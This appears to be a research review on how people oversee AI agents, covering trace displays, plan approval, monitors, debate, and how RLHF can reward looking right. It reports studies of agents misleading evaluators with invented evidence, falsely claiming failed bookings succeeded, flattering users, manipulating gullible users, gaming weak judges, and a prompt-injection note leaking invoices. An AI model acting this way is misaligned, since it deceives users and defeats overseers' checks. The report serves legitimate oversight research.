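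A retired woman reviewing her agent's choice of savings product cares a great deal but knows very little, and neither group has that combination. Caring would probably make her read the contract for longer than a paid tester, and it might lead her to ask the agent more questions. But in the coding study, people did some extra checking in 65 of 71 tasks and still left most of the errors in place, usually because they hadn't thought of the question that would have exposed them. The retired woman would have to know that some accounts don't allow early withdrawals before she could think to ask what happens if she needs the money in 2029.

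## Experiments on designs that help users oversee agents

The retired woman may not think to ask the question that would expose a bad savings product, but a better display might prompt her to. Researchers have tested designs in which users read a record of the agent's work, approve its plan, or watch it as it acts. Many participants were programmers or already used AI agents, so the results may overstate how well a layperson would do.

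### Reading a record of what the agent did

Many agents show a trace, a list of the steps they took and their stated reasons, often with screenshots. Even professionals often ignore it. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up partway through because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

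*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. Checking a ticket price takes no special knowledge, so the difficulty was mostly in seeing what the agent had done.

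The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 52% with a short text linked to screenshots. They recognised 65% with a "specification", which listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. Participants also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes a task. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible procedure and leaves out the details where the errors occur.

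In the third study, 12 new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a display that added a specification. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the trace and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with the new display. The published averages imply that the two additional correct judgments came from accepting right answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

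Participants caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the increase came from the green check marks, which appeared beside every requirement the agent classified as met, even when it was wrong. The study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. Many participants also redid the task themselves in a browser, which a lay principal often can't do.

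The list of assumptions seems the most useful part for her. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, an assumption that affected the price, and only two participants noticed. Anyone can correct an assumption about where they live. A savings agent could write, "I assumed you won't need this money before the end of 2033." However, the researchers wrote the lists in the last two studies by hand, and an agent writing its own list will leave out any assumption it fails to identify.

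### Approving a plan or a consequence

A user can approve an agent's plan before it starts, instead of reviewing the finished work. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they were visible. Plan-based strategies therefore suit lay users, who may not recognise a problematic action when they see one.

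Users also have to judge the agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied 248 people using agents for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users gave the necessary help, but people misplaced their trust in plans that only seemed plausible. Experts also take shortcuts when judging an agent's work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

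A plan also comes before the agent has found anything, so approving one would not tell the woman about a seven-year lock.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that shows an action's consequence. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user could tell that sending the report would break the rule only by knowing the earlier steps.

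The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and randomly or otherwise divided them among four displays, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six unsafe ones:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
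| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each display.

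How much the small fall in legitimate approvals matters depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the earlier worked example, a right action gains $1,000 and a wrong one loses $10,000. If 10% of actions are wrong, asking is worth $275 with the short description and $531 with the consequence display. If 1% are wrong, asking is worth $853 with the short description and $826 with the consequence display, both less than the $890 from acting without asking. These figures assume that people would respond the same way if unsafe requests were rare. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so reviewers had little chance to get used to approving everything.

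This design suits a lay principal unusually well because it repeats her instruction word for word and lets her compare the result with it, without having to understand how the agent got there. But this works only if the result can clearly violate her instruction, as it can with "summary totals only". "Somewhere safe that pays more" doesn't clearly forbid locking her money up for seven years, so the display would also have to mention facts she never asked about.

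### Reporting choices the agent did not mention

A second AI system, called a monitor, could review an agent's work and point out consequential choices, with the evidence for each. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors. In one example, a program should count only exactly matching answers as correct, but its code counts answers with a similar meaning. The existing tests still pass, although the score means something different.

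One part of the benchmark removes requirements from a software project's documentation and checks whether the monitor detects the gaps. Another changes the code in five places without making the existing tests fail. The third uses 100 real sessions in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. The monitor is given only the part of the session before the objection and must identify the disputed choice and the evidence for it.

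Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. Organising the record into linked pieces of evidence improved most results, but on the real sessions no model scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures, where 1 would be perfect. A user who relied on such a monitor would still miss many choices that mattered. The scores also don't show whether people make better decisions after reading the monitors' reports. They may not, since the specification display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

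The real sessions are also limited because they include only choices that a programmer noticed and objected to, whereas a lay principal most needs to hear about the choices she would never notice. To build a similar test for savings or insurance, experts would have to review agents' work and mark the choices that customers should have been told about.

### Making people think before they see the answer

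Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they can rely on an AI system's answer, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They want developers to add friction at important points, and warn that long-term use of automation weakens the skills people need for oversight. Their position paper draws on other people's research, so it doesn't show which kinds of friction help people oversee agents.

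People who answer a question themselves before seeing an assistant's answer can still be misled by it. The dermatologists in the previous section answered alone first, but still gave up 35% of their right answers when the assistant was wrong. Nobody in that study saw the assistant's answer first, so it doesn't measure how much answering alone first helped.

A lay principal may also know too little to form an answer before seeing the agent's. If an agent asked the woman to pick a savings product before showing its own choice, she would be guessing. It could instead ask when she might need the money, which she can answer. It should ask this before showing her the rates, so that an attractive rate doesn't influence her.

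### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some agents let the user watch them work and interrupt them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* using dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. They built 16 sample websites, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data.

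Twenty-two adults, recruited through social media and word of mouth, did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching recordings, which they could pause or skip. Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Avoidance was higher when supervising for ten patterns, the same for four and lower for two.

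The supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This counted as a success, although a real user would not have completed her purchase. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. When supervising, they tended to look only where the agent looked. One said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones".

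Operator's own caution may explain much of the improvement. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 patterns 98% of the time, but avoided the five Operator had asked about only 54% of the time. Each pattern's rate comes from roughly 11 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, an agent that asks only about hard cases may leave users with the decisions they are most likely to get wrong.

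These participants were probably closer to ordinary consumers than the technology workers in the trace studies were, but they used invented personal details and had nothing to lose. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) argues that experience and better models won't remove the basic difficulty, because users will still need to know what an agent is doing and when to step in.

### How often an agent should ask

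Asking after every step wastes the user's time, while asking only at the end can mean redoing the whole task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when to ask so that a task takes as little time as possible. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask after step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ q(m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

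Here C is the time she needs to confirm the work, and P is the chance that every step since i is right. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j. The sum covers each step m where the first error might be, and q(m) is the probability that it is there. If it is, she spends D(m) finding the error and F(m) explaining the correction, the agent spends R(m) redoing the work, and the task continues from the last good step. The method works backwards from the end of the task and at each point picks the j with the lowest total.

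Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the schedule, compared with 265 when the agent asked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the extra checks. The checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late.

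The model assumes that users can tell whether a step is correct when asked. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as an error, partly because the agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Non-expert users often face this kind of uncertainty. The model also treats every step before a confirmed one as correct, so if the user approves a mistake, nobody looks for it again.

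This model measures an error by the time it takes to redo the work, so it doesn't account for financial losses such as an exit charge of $6,400. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model and making checks compulsory for high-stakes actions.

Frequent questions also tire the person answering them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Perplexity and Anthropic regard this approval fatigue as a core weakness of their confirmation prompts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. The chance of catching a dangerous action is

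r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K))

where n is the number of reviews so far and K is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With K set at 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy asked about 64% of actions and let 42% through.

No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Most of the simulated actions were dangerous, which is not true of a normal consumer agent. The simulated reviewers also start out much too careful, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. But if reviewers' attention does run out, an agent should save its questions for decisions like the seven-year lock.

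### Who checks the automatic check

Traces, consequence displays and cognitive forcing are meant to improve the user's own judgment. A gate, such as Anthropic's automatic check, which caught 89% of dangerous commands, replaces that judgment by blocking actions automatically. A monitor falls in between, because the user still decides but the monitor determines what she considers.

Hossain and colleagues also tried the system behind their consequence display as a gate. In 120 runs containing an attack, one agent carried out a forbidden action 52 times without the gate and 6 times with it. For a second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The gate blocked anything it couldn't assess, so only 77% of legitimate tasks succeeded when records were incomplete.

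This gate enforces a rule the user has set, so it protects her without imposing someone else's opinion of what is good for her. A gate that refused every savings product with an exit charge would enforce its maker's opinion. In either case, she can't judge how well the gate works, so it is another credence good.

Somebody else therefore has to test it, on harmless actions as well as harmful ones. The test should also include mistaken reports. Hossain and colleagues showed their volunteers only correct statements of the consequences, and they want a further study of whether people notice when the display is wrong.

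A human expert could check the most important decisions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations using agents give oversight to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, and allow independent review of incidents. Consumers rarely have access to such a person, but they could hire one. If an independent adviser charged $200 to review the seven-year product, the reviews would cover their cost if they prevented one $3,600 loss in every 18 purchases. This would work only if the adviser earned nothing from the sale and the agent recognised that the purchase was worth sending to an expert.

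## Experiments on supervising and training models with judges who know less

AI developers face a version of the lay principal's problem. They improve a model partly by having people judge its work, and those people often know less about the task than the model does. Training on their judgments should produce better agents if they can still tell good work from bad, but otherwise it may produce agents that are better at getting approval.

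### Getting good answers from a model that knows more

In sandwiching experiments, non-experts supervise a model and experts then score the result. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no medical training trying to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. A method that kept passing this kind of test might be safe to use later on tasks that no expert could grade.

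Their own experiment was simpler and used existing answer keys instead of experts. One group answered 100 specialised exam questions, and another answered 100 questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. People who could chat with an unreliable model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These figures cover only four people per task, because they leave out a fifth person in each group who had beaten the model without help.

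Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found a less encouraging explanation. People who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting what the model says. That strategy can outperform both the person alone and the model alone without the person detecting any of the model's mistakes. It no longer outperforms the model once the model knows everything the person knows.

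Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they questioned a model, but the model scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, against 69% for the rest, and the planned test found no overall benefit. However, the arguments seemed to help when the model's own answer was wrong. People answered correctly in 72 cases where the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. A customer could also notice a savings agent contradicting itself about withdrawals,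 but would not have this clue if the agent was consistently mistaken.

The second study gave people more time and internet access. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an AI system's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help. Ten other people who did their research without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

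Researching the system's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the system's claims. The retired woman might look up the bank her agent recommends, find that it is insured, as the agent said, and feel surer about the seven-year product, even though the insurance has nothing to do with its exit charge.

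### Letting two models argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If one system argued for the seven-year product and the other for the account with free withdrawals, the second would have a strong reason to mention the exit charge, so the woman would hear about it without having to think of the question herself.

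*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes a history of the early experiments, which had mixed results. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges, but debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In that setting, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped non-expert judges, who reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues recount that judges with a single adviser agreed more often with a stronger one, whether or not it was right, and became less accurate.

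Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued against a judge who was right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time.

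However, the researchers assigned the adviser its side at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Their figures imply that people were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate, and a more accurate one would have beaten it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which debate or a similar method had beaten an adviser that chose its own answer. Debate is therefore most useful to a lay principal who has reason to doubt her agent, for example because its maker earns a commission.

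Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people, on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In one group, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, again with an assigned side, made no significant difference. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across the three groups, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points, and the judges were still wrong roughly 40% of the time.

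AI judges would be cheaper, but debate helped them less reliably. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

### Why training on approval rewards looking right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically, has three steps. First, people rate examples of a model's work. Second, another model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Third, the first model produces a great deal of new work, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly. None of these steps checks whether the work is right, so correctness affects the training only as far as it affects the ratings.

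The reviewer from the earlier worked example shows how weak that effect can be. Let p be the share of the agent's work that is wrong, c her catch rate, and f the share of right work she rejects. The share she approves is

(1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − c)

Training can raise this number by reducing mistakes, which lowers p, or by making mistakes harder to notice, which lowers c. Each percentage point taken off p raises approvals by only c − f points. As before, suppose 10% of the work is wrong and she rejects 5% of right work:

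| | Reviewer who catches 80% of errors | Reviewer who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals at the start | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| If the agent stops making mistakes | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| If its mistakes become 10 points harder to catch | 88.5% | 95.1% |

With the weak reviewer, disguising mistakes slightly better raises approvals more than eliminating them altogether, while with the good reviewer, eliminating them raises approvals far more than disguising them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever earned approval. Collecting more ratings won't fix it, because even a million ratings will average out only random slips, not errors that most reviewers miss for the same reason.

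### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. All earned more for correct judgments.

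For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
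|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more correct than before. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers to two-option questions, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

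After training, the wrong answers came with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused these problems, rather than training itself.

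These evaluators could have judged much of the work properly with more time, but more time would often not be enough for a lay principal. The study did not compare more and less capable evaluators, so it can't show how much worse the effect would be for her.

### Training on users' own ratings

Companies may also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with language models playing the users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the agent's booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned an error. After training, the agent often told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

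In another setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users. Only 2% of the users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The effect persisted when the background information no longer mentioned gullibility.

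Harm aimed at so few people is hard to find. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. A savings agent could learn a milder version of the same behaviour, explaining exit charges only to customers who ask about them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the agent from falsely claiming success, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed. In its written reasoning, the therapy chatbot almost always justified its harmful replies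 as good for the user, so an agent's statement that it is protecting someone is poor evidence that it is doing so.

The researchers designed these simulated users to be exploitable, so the study shows what training can produce, not how often this happens in products. Mitchell and colleagues have since argued that AI agents add a further problem. People who are tired of approving an agent's actions may accept any confident summary that is easy to skim, and if the company treats their approvals as successes, training will produce more such summaries.

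*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether debate could keep a model from exploiting a weaker judge. The study trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model rather than a human as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued against its answers, the judge stayed reliable, and the model reached a higher accuracy and kept it. But without limits on the model and the critic, the critic could learn to exploit the judge instead.

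### Users who preferred flattery

Real users also reward replies that serve them badly. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared replies from 11 models with human replies and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that each of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

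The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Many participants in the experiments described flattering replies as "objective" or "honest".

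Each person saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between the two. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Advice about a quarrel with a friend also can't be checked against a known answer, as a claim about the terms of a savings contract can. The direction of the effect still matters for agents that give warnings. An agent that tells the woman her plan has a serious drawback is likely to get a lower rating than one that congratulates her on it, and she has no way of knowing which agent served her better.

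Lay users' ratings are therefore a poor training signal for the tasks where they most need help. If an agent sends an email to the wrong person, the user will probably notice and rate it badly, but if it chooses the wrong savings product, her rating will mostly reflect how the recommendation sounded. Her ratings can still be useful on matters she knows about, such as whether the agent understood her request, asked too many questions or respected her wish to keep money away from her son. A company could train on those ratings without treating her overall satisfaction as a measure of the quality of the financial advice.

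### What could replace users' ratings

Experts could grade the work instead. They would recognise the exit charge. A model also usually has no information about the person grading it, so it can't adapt its work to that person's weaknesses as it can with a user. But expert grading is expensive, and experts in a hurry can be misled, as Wen and colleagues' programmers were. An expert who sees only the contract and the agent's recommendation also doesn't know about the woman's roof or her son. To grade the advice properly, the expert would need to know her circumstances and check whether the agent had asked about them. On tasks where models outperform experts, the developer must still rely on methods like debate.

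A company could also ask customers to rate the agent later, once they know how things turned out. A traveller who rates the booking agent after the trip will know whether the ticket existed, so delayed ratings would catch the false confirmations, though not necessarily the agent's habit of talking people out of travelling. Delayed ratings work less well for savings, because the company will have replaced the agent many times by the time a seven-year product matures. The outcome also depends on luck. In the earlier example, if each customer has a 30% chance of needing the money early, the locked product is worth $2,840 on average, yet 30 out of 100 buyers will leave early and regret it. A company would therefore have to compare large groups of similar customers. Even after seven years, a customer may be unable to rate the advice well, because advice about savings is a credence good.

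Developers can avoid relying on human judgment by training models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs with tests. The checks must be thorough, since Wen and colleagues' models learned to pass simple tests with faulty programs. This method also doesn't cover choosing a savings product, which has no checkable answer. Good habits learned on checkable tasks might carry over to such choices, but this needs testing. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others.

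However, a grader with the contract can check some parts of the savings task, such as whether the agent stated the seven-year term, calculated the exit charge correctly and reported any step that failed. Rewarding accurate reports would remove much of the reward for hiding the drawbacks, though it would not teach an agent which product suits the woman.

A company that keeps using approvals needs to know how reliable they are. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. The company could then ignore approvals on the kinds of task where reviewers miss most of the errors. It would have to run the test with paid reviewers or simulated transactions, because a customer who missed a planted error in a real purchase would be left with the wrong savings product.

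## Records of agents in use

Most of the experiments described so far used planted errors or invented tasks. Records of agents handling people's own belongings, code and email are more realistic, but they mostly contain what somebody noticed, clicked or complained about. They usually omit mistakes that the principal never noticed.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

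Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and employees didn't know which one it was until they had answered a survey about all four. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

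Employees did better with the stronger model. The last column below gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were really equally good:

| Outcome | Effect of having the stronger agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
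| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger agent was worth roughly 12% or 13% of the price on each trade. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated price advantage may be somewhat too high because the agents chose their trading partners, and Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

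Employees barely noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

This is only weak evidence that they couldn't tell which agent had served them better. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Those who preferred Haiku's results also weren't necessarily mistaken, since someone may like one set of purchases more even if it cost a few dollars extra.

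Still, these were ordinary goods that anyone could inspect. An owner couldn't learn from a single deal, though, what price a better agent would have got. The survey let employees compare four markets, which a normal customer can't do.

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice. The instruction to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had given higher asking prices in their interviews. Telling the agent what they wanted for an item seems to have mattered more than telling it how to negotiate. This is good news for lay principals, who usually know what they want better than how to negotiate for it.

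One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Asking him first would almost certainly have prevented this, because he knew what he owned.

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they traded with colleagues. People with weak agents would probably do worse in a market full of professional sellers.

### Conversations that users rated highly

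Ratings from ordinary users are another reason to doubt that satisfied people have been well served. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that it might disempower people. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

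The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships and health. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages and seem to have sent them word for word. A few later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

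The researchers also studied conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This agrees with the experiments in which people preferred flattering chatbots. Training on ratings might not correct the problem, because even a reward model built to give helpful, honest and harmless replies high scores sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher in a test on artificial prompts.

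However, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what people did after the conversation. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The researchers acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, not just a momentary preference that people would regret.

On this definition, a person who lets an AI system decide isn't disempowered as long as the result fits what she cares about. But an agent that replaced her values with its own would risk disempowering her, even if it did so to help her.

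### What users approve and reject

Coding agents offer some of the best records of how people supervise AI, because the software can log each approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate of 93%.

A 97% approval rate could come from careful or careless reviewers. If 3% of requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. If only 1% should be refused, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of the bad requests and refused 2.9% of the harmless ones would also approve 97%. The experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command is better evidence of carelessness.

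The 97% figure also excludes prompts that people have turned off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

People may reject a plan only to adjust it, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes either. But it does suggest that they read plans and have opinions about them. A plan is closer to the user's goal than a single command is, and people seem to want control at that level. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20% of those about how to do it. Clients and their lawyers divide decisions in much the same way.

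### Comparing manual and automatic checks

Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. To see whether it also prevents harm in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Of those that used the automatic check, 2.4% did.

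Users chose whether to turn on the automatic check, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Those who turned it on may have been more experienced or doing safer work.

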